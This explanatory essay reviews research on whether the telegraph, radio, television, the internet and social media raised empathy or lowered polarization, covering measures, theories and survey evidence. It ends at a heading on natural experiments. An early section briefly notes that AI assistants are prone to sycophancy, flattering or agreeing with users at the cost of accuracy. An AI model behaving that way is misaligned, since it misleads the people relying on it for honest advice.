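# Did earlier communication technologies increase empathy? The evidence and what it implies for AI assistants

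## What was promised, and how the promise can be tested

New communication technologies have often raised the hope that people who can reach one another more easily will also understand one another better. Politicians, preachers and journalists voiced this hope about the telegraph in the 1850s, and others repeated it about radio, television and the internet. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have since tested parts of it, mainly on radio, the internet and social media, and more recently on AI assistants. These assistants are general-purpose conversational programs, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that run on a large language model, a system that learns to produce text from enormous amounts of existing text.

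### From the telegraph to the internet

In August 1858 engineers completed the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, between Newfoundland and Ireland. Queen Victoria used it to send her congratulations to President James Buchanan. Buchanan replied that he hoped it would prove "a bond of perpetual peace and friendship between the kindred nations", according to the text The Spectator printed on 28 August. In the same message he proposed that the Christian nations declare the cable neutral and respect its messages even in wartime, so he evidently still thought war was possible.

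Ezra Stiles Gannett, a Boston minister, went further in *The Atlantic telegraph*, a sermon of 8 August 1858: "Men who talk together daily cannot hate or disown one another." But he doubted that the cable would make anyone more virtuous, and thought it quite likely that people would abuse their new opportunities. In Laura Elmer's *The Telegraph Cable*, a dialogue for a children's magazine that November, a boy called Ned explains how the cable would bring peace. Whenever a quarrel threatened, the two sides would exchange messages until each had explained itself and they were friends again.

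The friendliness had limits. An 1858 editorial reproduced by the Walt Whitman Archive said the British and American peoples felt their "old prejudices and rivalries must be set aside", but it celebrated the union of "the great Anglo-Saxon race", not of mankind. In 1854 Thoreau had suspected that the two countries, like Maine and Texas, might have little to tell each other, according to American Heritage's *1858 One Hundred And Twenty-five Years Ago* (1983). The cable failed after three weeks, too soon to show whether the hopes or the doubts were justified.

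In September 1936, 28 governments, not including Germany, Italy or Japan, agreed to a treaty on radio, the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (League of Nations, 1937). It aimed at "better mutual understanding between peoples" and bound the governments to keep their stations from inciting war. By 1939, broadcasting "serves often to incite hatred throughout the world", according to the preface to Grandin's *The Political Use of the Radio* (1939). David Sarnoff, president of the Radio Corporation of America, hoped in 1931 that television would bring "a finer and broader understanding between all the peoples of the world" (reprinted by his company in *Pioneering in Television*, 1946). In *Being Global*, a lecture from the late 1990s, Negroponte predicted that the internet would bring "global understanding and peace". In *Facebook IPO*, his letter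 to prospective investors, Zuckerberg (2012) wrote that sharing leads to "a better understanding of the lives and perspectives of others".

Mosco (2002), in *From Here to Banality*, traced such promises from the telegraph to computer networks and argued that they recur because of "historical amnesia", in which each generation of enthusiasts forgets what the last one expected. Zuckerberg's later letter fits that explanation poorly, because he remembered the printing press and television as successes.

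A blog post in The New Atlantis listed the assumptions shared by enthusiasts for the telegraph and for Twitter: that no group's interests fundamentally conflict with another's, that conflict comes from a lack of information, that familiarity breeds affection, and that people are naturally compassionate and need only a technology powerful enough to bring it out. The post dismissed all of these as untrue, a claim about as sweeping as the original promise and supported by no more evidence. Some of the assumptions can be tested. Psychologists have a more careful version of the familiarity claim, the contact hypothesis, which holds that meetings between groups reduce prejudice under certain conditions.

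Any test also has to define communication, which has changed a good deal since 1858. A telegram went from one person to another whom the sender had chosen. On a social media platform, software called a feed algorithm chooses and orders the posts a user sees. Platforms also measure engagement, meaning clicks, replies, likes and time spent, and often try to increase it. A person can talk to an AI assistant with no other person involved, and assistants are prone to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Gannett's claim was about people who speak to each other every day, and it does not obviously extend to people who each speak every day to a machine.

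### Six outcomes inside one promise

"Understanding", as the enthusiasts used the word, covers at least six things that researchers measure separately.

| Outcome | Meaning | Common measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective-taking | Understanding what another person thinks or feels | Questionnaire, or a test of how well people guess the other side's views |
| Empathic concern | Caring about what another person feels | Questionnaire, sometimes a chance to give money or help |
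| Warmth towards an outgroup | Liking for a group one does not belong to, such as another party, ethnicity or nation | Feeling thermometer, a rating from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) |
| Affective polarization | The gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other | One thermometer rating minus another |
| Issue polarization | How far apart people's positions on policy are | Distance between the two sides' answers to policy questions |
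| Hostile behaviour | Acts that harm or threaten members of an outgroup | Counts of abusive posts, assaults or hate crimes |

Empathy consists of perspective-taking and empathic concern. Psychologists usually treat it as a trait, a general disposition towards other people. Warmth towards an outgroup is narrower because it concerns one named group. Issue polarization is about policy and need not involve feelings.

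The promises belong in different rows of this table. Zuckerberg's concerns perspective-taking. Gannett's is about hatred, so it belongs with warmth. Buchanan was predicting behaviour. The New Atlantis post quotes two claims about Twitter, Clay Shirky's that it "makes us empathize" and Gordon Brown's that because of it "You cannot have Rwanda again". Evidence that Twitter makes people empathize would do very little to show that it prevents genocide. Peace might even come without any gain in understanding. Guglielmo Marconi, the radio pioneer, told Narodny in *Marconi's Plans for the World* (1912) that wireless would make war impossible "because it will make war ridiculous", but the interview was about wireless power and public ownership, and he did not describe peoples getting to know one another.

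Some of these outcomes can change while others stay the same, as an invented case shows. Anna wants a higher tax on petrol. Her neighbour Ben votes for the other party and drives sixty kilometres to work. After reading his posts for some weeks, Anna can explain accurately why the tax worries him, and she feels bad about his fuel bills. She still wants the tax, and she still rates Ben's party at 25 on a scale from 0 to 100. Her perspective-taking and concern have increased, at least towards Ben, but her warmth towards his party and her view on policy have not changed. She might not score any higher on a general empathy questionnaire, because its questions are about people in general, not Ben.

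Perspective-taking can also go with outright hostility. A good propagandist knows very well what the other side feels.

Some defenders of the old hope have in effect adopted a weaker version, which requires only some of the measures to improve. The weblog Everything Is Miscellaneous granted that the century and a half after the telegraph was extraordinarily bloody, but argued that communication still makes people aware of differences that will not go away, which is what a "noisy peace" requires. On that view, the technology could have done some good even if issue polarization did not change. This prediction is more modest than Gannett's and probably more reasonable, though awareness of a difference could just as well increase dislike.

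### How the measures work

The best-known empathy questionnaire is the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which the psychologist Mark Davis published in 1980. One of its items for empathic concern is "I often have tender, concerned feelings for people less fortunate than me." Respondents choose one of five answers, from "does not describe me well" to "describes me very well". One of the items for perspective-taking is about trying to look at everybody's side of a disagreement before deciding. Each of these two scales has seven items, so moving up one step on a single item raises a person's average for that scale by one seventh of a point.

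When asked about their own empathy, people report how empathic they believe they are, or would like to seem. Someone can sincerely claim to see every side while badly misjudging what the other side thinks. Some researchers therefore test accuracy by asking supporters of one party what share of the other party's supporters hold a particular view, then comparing the guess with what those supporters say when asked directly.

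The feeling thermometer is simpler. Someone who rates their own side 80 and the other side 25 has a gap of 55 points, and that gap is the usual measure of affective polarization. The gap shrinks to 53 if their rating of the other side rises to 27, but also if their rating of their own side falls to 78. Affective polarization can therefore fall without anybody liking their opponents more, which is a reason to look at both ratings as well as the gap. People also tend to rate the other party's politicians more coldly than its ordinary voters, so answers to a question about "the party" depend partly on whom the respondent pictures.

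Two points on a thermometer and a seventh of a point on a questionnaire are hard to compare. Researchers therefore convert effects into standard deviations (SD). The SD is a measure of how much people differ from one another on a scale, and the conversion is a division:

effect in SD = (average of the group that got the treatment − average of the group that did not) ÷ SD

Suppose ratings of the other side have an SD of 20 points, so that a 2-point rise is 0.1 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a rise of that size moves a person from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile. A randomly chosen treated person would be warmer than a randomly chosen untreated person about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the treatment had no effect. An effect of 0.5 SD would move the middle person to about the 69th percentile. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD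 medium, but these labels are rough, and a small effect on each person may matter when a product has a billion users.

Such figures can mislead in several ways. The SD depends on who is in the sample, so the same 2 points come to only 0.08 SD in a group whose ratings vary more, with an SD of 25. An average also doesn't show how the change is spread. A 2-point rise could mean that everyone warmed slightly, or that one person in ten warmed by 20 points and the rest not at all. Small studies are also imprecise. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error is about ±0.28 SD, so an experiment of that size could easily miss a true effect of 0.1, and finding no effect is only weak evidence that there is none. With 1,000 in each group, the margin shrinks to about ±0.09 SD.

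### Four kinds of evidence

Surveys are the oldest source of evidence. Researchers ask the same questions every few years, of either a new sample or the same people, to measure how empathy or polarization has changed and among whom. They have much more trouble determining why. American students' scores on empathy questionnaires fell for years and later recovered, but many things besides their phones changed over that time. Comparing heavy and light users of a technology at one moment does not solve the problem, because people who already dislike the other party may spend the most time arguing about it online.

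A natural experiment gets closer to a cause by using an accident of geography, timing or policy in place of random assignment. For example, a hill may block a radio signal from one village but not the next. If the two villages were otherwise alike, a later difference between them probably comes from the radio. This conclusion depends mainly on the villages having been alike, which researchers can check only in part, for instance by comparing incomes and voting records from before the station opened. The method's great advantage is that it covers whole communities, sometimes over years, and real events such as elections or violence. It is less useful for studying empathy, because few places have good records of what their inhabitants felt before and after a transmitter went up.

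In a randomised experiment, researchers assign people to conditions by chance, so they can attribute later differences to the condition rather than to the kind of person who chose it. They might change the feed algorithm for half the participants, or pair some of them with a stranger from the other party. In a deactivation study, they pay some people to leave a social media platform for a time and compare them with people who stay. This is the strongest of the four designs for establishing cause and effect, but it answers a narrower question than the one the enthusiasts raised. A person who leaves Facebook for a month still lives among friends, journalists and politicians who use it, so the study measures the effect of one person leaving, not the effect of a world without Facebook. Most experiments are also short and rely on volunteers, some of whom may guess what the researchers hope to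 find and answer accordingly.

Observation of products in use means studying what people do with a platform or an AI assistant, usually by analysing many posts or conversations. Nobody has to remember or describe their own behaviour, and researchers can find uses that no one thought to test in an experiment. However, the company that runs the product generally holds the data and decides who may study it. There is also no comparison group. Researchers can use logs to learn how often people ask an assistant for advice about a quarrel with a relative, and whether the assistant took the user's side, but not how the quarrel would have gone without the assistant. The logs also usually contain nothing from the relative.

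## Why connection might raise or lower understanding

Gannett believed that people who talk every day cannot hate each other. Nearly a century later, the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed a conditional version of this idea in *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954). Other researchers have since given reasons to expect that easier communication drives people apart.

### Contact and corrected beliefs

Allport's contact hypothesis holds that contact with people from another group reduces prejudice under four conditions: the groups have equal status in that setting, they share a goal, they have to cooperate to reach it, and an authority such as the law, an employer or a school supports the contact. An ethnically mixed football team with a fair coach satisfies all four, while a landlord who often talks to tenants of another ethnicity when collecting rent satisfies hardly any.

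Later psychologists explained how meeting people leads to liking them. *When is computer-mediated intergroup contact most promising?* (Schumann, Klein and colleagues, 2017) reviews research which found that contact reduces prejudice by making people less anxious about the outgroup and increasing their empathy. People then have to extend their warmer feelings about one person to the whole group, and this step can easily fail. For example, Anna may grow fond of Ben but decide that he is nothing like the rest of his party.

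Reis, Maniaci and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Familiarity Does Indeed Promote Attraction in Live Interaction* that contact can also worsen prejudice if it aggravates existing dislike and suspicion. The hypothesis therefore doesn't imply that online contact generally reduces prejudice. Two volunteers repairing a charity's software together come close to meeting Allport's conditions, but two strangers trading insults under a news article meet at most one, equal status. Anonymity might calm people who fear being judged, but Schumann and colleagues expected it to increase prejudice because a partner without a name or face seems less present.

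The four conditions also make the hypothesis hard to refute, since a defender can nearly always find one that a failed meeting lacked. A fair test requires researchers to say beforehand which conditions their meeting satisfies.

Another hopeful theory is that better information can reduce dislike even without friendship. Suppose Ben thinks that 60 per cent of Anna's party want to ban private cars, when the true figure is 15 per cent, and dislikes the party partly for that reason. If he reads what its supporters actually write, his guess should fall, and so should his dislike. This works only if his guess was too high. Had he guessed 5 per cent, the truth would have made him like the party less. His dislike also has to depend on the belief. If he believes the worst of the party because he already dislikes it, he will probably find another reason to dislike it. Finally, the supporters he reads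 have to be fairly typical, which is doubtful on social media.

### Limited attention

A more pessimistic argument is that technology greatly increases the number of people anyone can reach, but doesn't give anyone the time to deal with more of them. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson turned this argument into a mathematical model in *Electronic Communities* (1997), and later published the model as *Global Village or Cyber-Balkans?* (2005).

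Suppose a woman has time to talk to ten different people and lives in a village with 50 others, five of whom share her view on some question. Even if she prefers people who agree with her, at least five of her conversations must be with people who disagree. Online, among a million people in the same proportions, 100,000 agree with her, so all ten conversations can be with them. If she enjoys disagreement, she can have all ten with people who disagree, but she could already do that in the village. The internet exposes her to more disagreement only if the people around her are more uniform in their views than she would like. If 45 of the 50 villagers agreed with her, for example, she could talk to at most five people who disagreed in the village, but to ten online.

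In the model, each person *i* has a list of numbers, *P<sub>i</sub>*, recording how much they know about each topic. The similarity between two people is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

S<sub>ij</sub> = (P<sub>i</sub> · P<sub>j</sub>) ÷ (‖P<sub>i</sub>‖ × ‖P<sub>j</sub>‖)

The similarity index equals 1 if two people know the same things in the same proportions and 0 if their knowledge does not overlap. For example, someone who knows equally about baking and brewing (1, 1, 0) and someone who knows equally about brewing and butchery (0, 1, 1) have a similarity of 1 ÷ (√2 × √2), or 0.5. A second index measures separation between communities. It is 0 if everyone belongs to every community and 1 if no two communities share a member.

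Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson proved that if people have unlimited attention, universal access brings similarity to 1 and separation to 0, which is the optimists' global village. If people have limited attention and prefer others of their own type, universal access increases separation. In their example of twelve people of three types, moving from local to global contact cut average similarity from 0.77 to 0.27 and raised separation from 0.35 to 1.

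Even a mild preference for one's own type has this effect. In another illustration, everyone had global access and two connections. Separation was 0.49 when people did not care whom they met, 0.84 when they reserved one connection for their own type, and 1 when they reserved both. Extra time for conversation did not reduce separation if people spent it with more of their own type, but a preference for variety reversed the result.

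The model covers who talks to whom and what they know, but not how they feel. Concluding that separation leads to dislike therefore requires assuming that the missing conversations would have improved how people felt about each other, an assumption much like Allport's. The model also dates from a time when people mostly looked for things online. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson quoted a 1996 American court finding that internet users seldom met content "by accident", which is no longer true of people who use algorithmic feeds.

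The evidence on political contact has so far supported the optimists' half of the model, or at least has not supported the pessimists' half. In *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to "Maelstrom" of Societal Division* (Hendrix, 2022), the computational social scientist Petter Törnberg says that most research on Twitter and Facebook has found quite a lot of interaction across party lines.

### Separate disputes becoming one

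Törnberg argued in *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022) that digital media polarize people by leading them to interact with others outside their local area.

His argument rests on a computer simulation. *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics* (2025), which borrows its mechanism, describes it as an extension of the political scientist Robert Axelrod's model of how culture spreads. Simulated people copy attributes from one another and interact more readily with those who resemble them. When they meet only their neighbours, each place settles into its own mixture of attributes, which members of both parties share. A Republican in Mississippi may then resemble the Democrats next door more closely than the Republicans of Texas, an example from a university press release that India Education Diary reprinted as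 *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think*. Once people can interact at a distance, the local mixtures break down and opinions and tastes line up with party across the country, so the population divides into two camps even though each interaction makes the two people involved more alike.

When people's other loyalties and opinions line up with their party, opponents can have much less in common even if nobody becomes more extreme. Suppose religion, football team and opinion on a planned bypass each split the population in half. If these are unrelated to party and to each other, two people from opposite parties differ on all three with a probability of ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 8. Now suppose that nine in ten members of each party take their party's side on each matter. Two opponents then differ on a given one with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and on all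 three with a probability of about 0.55, if the three are otherwise unrelated. The population still splits evenly on every question, but most pairs of opponents now have none of the three in common.

The idea that sorting leads to dislike comes from older social theory and research on affective polarization. Sorting removes occasions when people who vote for different parties are on the same side. Törnberg told Hendrix that such occasions, like supporting the same football team, give them some understanding of each other.

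*The Rise of Affective Polarization*, a study of American data from 1952 to 2020, partly supports this step. It finds that the sorting of attitudes by party can explain 53 to 63 per cent of the rise in affective polarization since 1980, and that the relationship is probably causal. Demographic sorting explains no more than 2.5 per cent. This favours the part of Törnberg's theory about opinions over the part about social identity. However, attitude sorting has been increasing since 1972, so social media cannot have started it, though they may have sped it up.

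If Törnberg is right, making online conversation more polite would not be enough to prevent sorting, because friendly exchanges can sort people too. But his simulation shows only that the mechanism could work under the rules he chose, and we need data on real people to tell whether it did.

### Knowing more and liking less

Norton, Frost and Ariely (2007) argue in *Less is more* that people like a stranger less as they learn more about that person. On their account, people first assume that the stranger resembles them, and like the stranger for it. Each new fact may reveal a difference, and after the first difference people tend to read later facts as further differences.

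In one experiment, researchers gave people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology 4, 6, 8 or 10 traits, drawn at random from a list of 28, and asked how much they would like someone with those traits. People who saw more traits tended to give lower ratings (a correlation of −0.23, where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse relation). In another study, online daters who had been on a first date reported liking their partner less than did others who had not yet had theirs.

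Critics disputed both kinds of evidence. Ullrich, Krueger and colleagues (2013), in *More is not less*, argued that people average what they learn about someone. If three quarters of a person's traits are pleasant, a random list of 4 or 10 traits will be three quarters pleasant on average, so the length of the list should make no difference. Their simulation and two studies fitted this explanation better. Norton, Frost and Ariely (2013), in *Less is often more, but not always*, conceded exceptions but stood by the general claim.

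The largest replication also failed. *Does learning more about others impact liking them?* (Horsham, Haydock-Symonds and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered study of 801 American students, found a correlation very close to zero between the number of traits shown and liking. In one comparison, as in the original study, four traits produced more liking than eight. But among participants who saw the first trait as unlike themselves, liking rose from the first trait to the fifth and then levelled off, whereas the 2007 theory predicts a decline. Horsham and colleagues did not repeat the studies of online daters.

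Reis and colleagues found a flaw in the study of first dates. Everyone who rated a partner after the date had come back to the dating site, so their dates had presumably gone badly. Reis and colleagues also thought a list of traits was a poor substitute for getting to know someone, and ran two experiments with real conversations between strangers of the same sex. In one experiment, pairs who discussed six questions rated their attraction to each other, meaning liking and closeness, at 4.17 on a seven-point scale, against 3.55 for pairs who discussed two. The difference was 0.91 SD, but the experiment had only 25 pairs. In the other, 110 pairs chatted online between one and eight times, and attraction rose with the number of chats.

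Norton, Frost and Ariely objected in *Does familiarity breed contempt or liking?* (2011) that these conversations were far from everyday life and particularly likely to produce liking. The two sides eventually wrote a joint paper, *When does familiarity promote versus undermine interpersonal attraction?* (Finkel, Norton and colleagues, 2015), in which they proposed that the effect of familiarity depends on the kind of relationship and the stage it has reached.

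The evidence does not support a general law that people like others less as they learn more about them. For lists of traits, it now suggests that learning more has no effect on liking. The results for live conversation are encouraging, but Reis and colleagues paired students from the same university who had no existing conflict, so their study does not show that eight chats would help two people who already dislike each other's party.

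### Hostility that attracts attention

A platform could also lower understanding through its choice of posts. In this theory, people click on and answer hostile posts more than mild ones, so a feed algorithm that favours engagement shows more of them, even if nobody designed it to look for hostility. Readers assume these posts are typical of the other side and like that side less. Writers notice that hostile posts get more responses and write more of them.

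Connection can also create false beliefs about a group instead of correcting them. Suppose supporters of one party write 1,000 posts, 50 of them hostile, and each hostile post draws three times as many reactions as a mild one. If a feed shows posts in proportion to their reactions, about 14 per cent of what it shows will be hostile (150 ÷ 1,100), compared with 5 per cent of the posts written. A reader who treats the feed as a fair sample will think the party is nearly three times as hostile as it is.

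An algorithm could promote extreme content without anyone intending it to. Nick Clegg's defence of Facebook, that its incentives do not favour deliberately promoting such content, does not rule this out. Törnberg, who thinks that platforms highlight the strongest disagreements, told Hendrix, "It's not like Twitter wants to create a polarized society." People who produce hyper-partisan material, by contrast, may want money or political influence, according to *Inoculation reduces social media engagement with affectively polarized content*.

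Unlike the other theories, this one applies only where something ranks messages by the reaction they get, so it gives no reason to expect harm from the telegraph or private email.

### Telling the theories apart

A fall in warmth after a town gets broadband would fit several of these theories at once. More specific observations can separate them.

| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
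|---|---|---|
| Contact | People assigned to cooperate with a member of an outgroup become warmer to the whole group | All four conditions hold, but warmth to the group does not change |
| Corrected beliefs | Guesses about the other side improve, and dislike falls most among those who were most wrong | Guesses improve, but dislike does not fall |
| Limited attention | With wider access, people who prefer their own kind meet fewer opponents, and people who like variety meet more | People who prefer their own kind meet as many opponents as before |
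| Sorting | After distant contact becomes easy, local differences within parties shrink and dislike between parties grows | Sorting proceeds just as fast in places without such contact |
| Less is more | People assigned to learn more about a stranger like the stranger less | Liking stays the same or rises |
| Engagement selection | Ranking by engagement shows users more hostility, and removing the hostile posts reduces dislike | Hostile posts draw no extra reactions, or removing them changes no feelings |

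The theories conflict most directly over exposure to opponents, and experiments have found effects in both directions. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* reports that seeing opposing views on Twitter increased polarization in one experiment, while seeing opposing news on Facebook reduced affective polarization in another. Neither experiment is a strong test of Allport's hypothesis, because a person can read an opponent's posts or newspaper without cooperating with anyone.

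## Surveys of empathy and polarization over time

American students' scores on empathy questionnaires fell as the internet spread, most steeply after 2000, whereas they should have risen if easier communication made people more empathic. Scores then recovered from about 2008, while smartphones and social media were spreading fastest.

### American students

In *Changes in dispositional empathy in American college students over time*, Konrath, O'Brien and Hsing (2011) used cross-temporal meta-analysis, which reconstructs a trend from studies that weren't designed to measure one. They collected 72 samples of American college students (13,737 people) who had completed at least one scale of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index between 1979 and 2009. They plotted each sample's average score against the year and fitted a straight line, giving larger samples more weight. Since everyone was a student,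 the line compares people of similar age from different generations.

For empathic concern the line was:

average score = 31.771 − 0.0140 × year

Students' average score for empathic concern fell from 4.06 in 1979 to 3.64 in 2009, on a scale from 1 to 5, and their score for perspective-taking fell from 3.66 to 3.36. Language Log's *Psycho kids today*, a critical blog post that quotes these figures, converts them into falls of about 0.65 SD and 0.44 SD. These falls are about what you would see if the average student had answered one step lower on three of the seven items about concern and on two of the seven about perspective-taking.

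In a University of Michigan press release, *Empathy*, Konrath described the fall as "about 40 percent". The Chronicle of Higher Education was still repeating the figure in 2012. The average scores had fallen by only 10 and 8 per cent. The 40 per cent figure may come from percentile ranks. A student with the average concern score of 2009 would have ranked at about the 26th percentile in 1979, and one with the average perspective-taking score at about the 33rd. Those ranks are 48 and 34 per cent below the 50th, or about 41 per cent on average. Few newspaper readers would have understood "40 per cent lower in empathy" that way.

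The trend is also based on 72 sample averages, not 13,737 independent observations, so a few unusual samples near either end could change its slope. Psychologists often recruit students who need course credit, and who may not resemble students in general. The questionnaire also relies on people's ratings of their own empathy. Language Log cites a 1983 review by Eisenberg and Lennon, which found that women scored well above men on such ratings, but not when researchers measured physiological reactions or unobtrusively watched people's faces and gestures. Some of the decline may therefore reflect a weaker wish to appear caring.

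Konrath and her co-authors suspected that social media was one of the causes. The Los Angeles Times' *College students may be lacking in empathy, study finds* (2010) quotes them as writing that skills learned in online friendships "might not translate into smooth social relations in real life".

The next decade of data didn't support that suspicion. *Empathy trends in American youth between 1979 and 2018* (Konrath, Breithaupt and colleagues, 2024) extended the series and fitted a curve that can bend twice, because a straight line cannot show a recovery. Both perspective-taking and empathic concern had risen since 2009. Perspective-taking also rose in the American Freshman Survey, and concern rose in Monitoring the Future. Both surveys are nationally representative, so the recovery is not just a product of convenience samples. According to Scientific American's *The kids are all right*, the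 lowest scores came in 2007, the year the first iPhone went on sale.

Accounts differ on how far scores recovered. Scientific American reports that empathy ended higher than at any time in the previous 39 years, while the university's press release, reprinted by NonProfit PRO, says it almost returned to the highs of the 1970s. Either way, scores regained most of what they had lost, so the rise was probably around half an SD.

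Nobody knows what caused the recovery. It began with the Great Recession, but the press release says the researchers could rule out economic variables such as unemployment. They found that empathy was higher in lonelier periods, and Konrath suggests that lonely people may crave connection. Scientific American favours warmer parenting and school programmes that teach emotional skills. It reports that the share of American schools with such programmes grew from 46 per cent in 2017–18 to 83 per cent in 2023–24, but that growth came too late to affect students surveyed by 2018. These explanations all rely on two things having changed at about the same time, which was also the weakness of blaming social media.

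There is very little evidence from after 2018. Vitaglione and Van Allen (2024) surveyed 178 people for a conference poster, *Is Trait Empathy Still Declining in American College Students?*, and found that a cognitive measure of empathy had kept falling while an emotional one had recovered. This adds only one sample to the original 72, and it cannot settle whether the recovery lasted through the pandemic or the arrival of AI assistants.

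### Chinese students and Dutch adolescents

Scores moved the other way in China during the same years. Liu and Xin (2025), in *Empathy Changes Among Chinese College Students in the Context of Marketization*, applied the same method to 89 studies of 48,400 students between 2009 and 2019. Empathic concern fell by 0.49 SD and perspective-taking by 0.50 SD. They also report a fall of 0.79 SD in "total empathy", but that score includes personal distress, the tendency to become overwhelmed when someone else is in trouble, and a decline in that tendency is not really a loss of empathy.

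The baseline is weak because only four samples, totaling 1,138 students, date from 2009 and 2010, compared with 17 samples and 11,717 students from 2019 alone. The fall in perspective-taking became statistically significant only after Liu and Xin controlled for region and type of publication. They also cite an earlier analysis of 18 samples that found perspective-taking rose between 2009 and 2015.

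Liu and Xin attribute the fall to China's transition to a market economy but did not test the effect of technology. Their marketization index rose over the decade, but so did many other things, and two of its five components were associated with higher total empathy. Still, if the Chinese decline is real, the spread of smartphones cannot have had a uniform effect on young people's empathy, since students' scores rose in one country and fell in the other.

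A better approach is to follow the same people. Vossen and Valkenburg (2016), in *Do social media foster or curtail adolescents' empathy?*, surveyed 942 Dutch adolescents aged 10 to 14 twice, a year apart. Those who used social media more showed increases in both understanding and sharing other people's feelings. This is direct evidence against the fear that social media make children less empathic, though it doesn't prove the opposite. Sociable children may use social media more and also be developing empathy faster for other reasons. Vossen and Valkenburg themselves said that the result needed replication, according to Pacific Standard's *Can Facebook Foster Adolescents' Empathy?*

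### Polarization by age and by country

While students' empathy fell and recovered, American affective polarization kept rising. According to Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, the average partisan rated their own party 27.4 points above the other in 1978 and 56.3 points above it in 2020. This increase of 1.08 SD is larger than any of the changes in empathy. The gap grew because people came to dislike the other party more. Their ratings of it fell by 6.2 points per decade while the gap widened by 5.6, which implies that their ratings of their own party fell slightly too.

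If the internet were the main cause, polarization should have grown fastest among the heaviest internet users. The same three economists tested this in *Is the Internet Causing Political Polarization?* (2017). Their index of nine measures mixes affective and issue polarization. It includes the thermometer gap, voting for the same party for president and the House of Representatives, and holding consistently liberal or conservative positions. Between 1996 and 2012, the index rose by 0.38 points among Americans aged 75 and over, but by only 0.05 among those under 40. In 2012, about 80 per cent of the younger group used social media, compared with less than 20 per cent of the older group.

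The published version, *Greater Internet use is not associated with faster growth in political polarization* (2017), compared people over 65 with people under 40 on eight measures of polarization. Seven rose more in the older group. In a 2017 brief for the Cato Institute, the economists reported that the index had risen twice as much in the older group as in the younger one over 20 years.

They named two ways the internet could still be responsible. It might affect older people much more strongly than younger ones, or it might polarize the young, who then influence their elders directly or through politicians and television. They did not rule these accounts out, but wrote that such effects would need to be quite large for the internet to be the main cause. However, in their data, internet access grew about as much among the old as among the young until 2008, and faster among the old after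 that. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence against social media as the main cause, since few old people used it, than against the internet in general.

Trends in other countries also fit poorly with a single technological cause. Boxell and colleagues compiled 149 surveys from twelve wealthy democracies over about four decades. Affective polarization rose in six, most in the United States, and fell in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany. Growth in the share of people getting news online was not associated with growth in polarization. NBER's *Affective Polarization in the Wealthy, Democratic World* summarises an earlier analysis of nine countries, in which internet use grew faster where polarization fell.

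But part of this period came before most people had the internet. After 2000, polarization trended upward in ten of the twelve countries, all except Britain and Germany. Most of these later trends are based on three to seven surveys each, and only the American rise and the German fall were statistically significant. Over the whole period, rising polarization was most closely associated with growing division between the parties' politicians, though twelve countries are too few for this to be more than a hint about causes.

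*Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* compared the same people at different times and found that using the platform was associated with an increase of 0.03 standard deviations in affective polarization. That is a tiny change, despite the word "substantial" in the title. Such increases might add up over the years or fade within hours, so we can't explain the national trend simply by multiplying them.

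### How empathy and dislike can rise together

After 2008, young Americans reported more empathy, while Americans in general grew colder towards the other party. Age explains part of this difference, because the empathy surveys covered students of about 20 and high school seniors, whereas polarization grew most among older Americans.

The questions also differ in that only the thermometer is about a party. If Anna becomes more concerned about refugees, she will score higher on concern, and she may also rate Ben's party lower for wanting to turn more of them away.

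Simas, Clifford and Kirkland (2020) found that Americans with more empathic concern liked their own party more and the other party less, while perspective-taking made no difference. A Dutch replication, *Empathic concern and perspective taking have opposite effects on affective polarization*, also found more polarization among people high in empathic concern, but less among those high in perspective-taking. These links do not prove that concern causes dislike, but they make it unsafe to treat a rise in general empathy, especially in empathic concern, as a sign that political hostility will fall.

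Mistaken beliefs can add to the effect. In Lumer's CNN article *Empathy is on the rise in young people*, the psychologist Jamil Zaki says that Americans imagine the other side to be twice as hateful and four times as violent as it is. A person who cares about victims has reason to dislike people they believe to be violent, even when the belief is false.

### A worldwide review

*A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media*, by Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, is the largest review of digital media and politics, but it does not cover empathy. The researchers gathered 496 articles published up to September 2021 and classified 354 associations between digital media use and ten political outcomes as good or bad for democracy.

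| Outcome | Usual finding where people used digital media more |
|---|---|
| Political participation | Higher |
| Political knowledge | Higher, with more exceptions |
| Trust in institutions | Lower |
| Polarization | Higher |
| Hate speech and hate crime | Higher |

Most findings of benefit came from emerging democracies in South America, Africa and South Asia, while most findings of harm came from Europe and the United States. Some of this contrast depends on what researchers chose to study and how they judged it. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues counted falling trust in government as harmful in an established democracy, but left the judgement to the reader when the government was authoritarian, since distrust may be a step towards removing that government.

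The review counts the direction of each link but not its size, so a barely detectable link with polarization counts as much as a strong one. Its polarization category also combines dislike of opponents with hostile or fragmented debate. The underlying studies may also be a biased selection. Researchers had pre-registered only 13 of the 354 measurements, meaning they had published their plans before analysing the data. Nine of the 13 pointed in a harmful direction, three in a beneficial one and one in neither. The review included few null results. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues asked other researchers for unpublished work and received nothing that met their criteria, but unpublished null results may still exist.

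The beneficial findings look less robust than the harmful ones. For outcomes such as participation, trust and knowledge, studies without open data reported 103 beneficial findings and 33 harmful ones, while studies with open data reported 19 beneficial and 14 harmful. The difference may come from the many participation surveys, which often don't share their data.

Only 24 of the articles used designs that can support a causal conclusion. These broadly agree with the rest that digital media tended to increase participation and knowledge, but also to increase polarization and reduce trust. This is compatible with the findings on age groups and countries, because the internet can polarize people somewhat without being the main reason polarization rose. In Boxell and colleagues' model, the internet accounts for a small share of the American increase.

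## Natural experiments with radio and the internet

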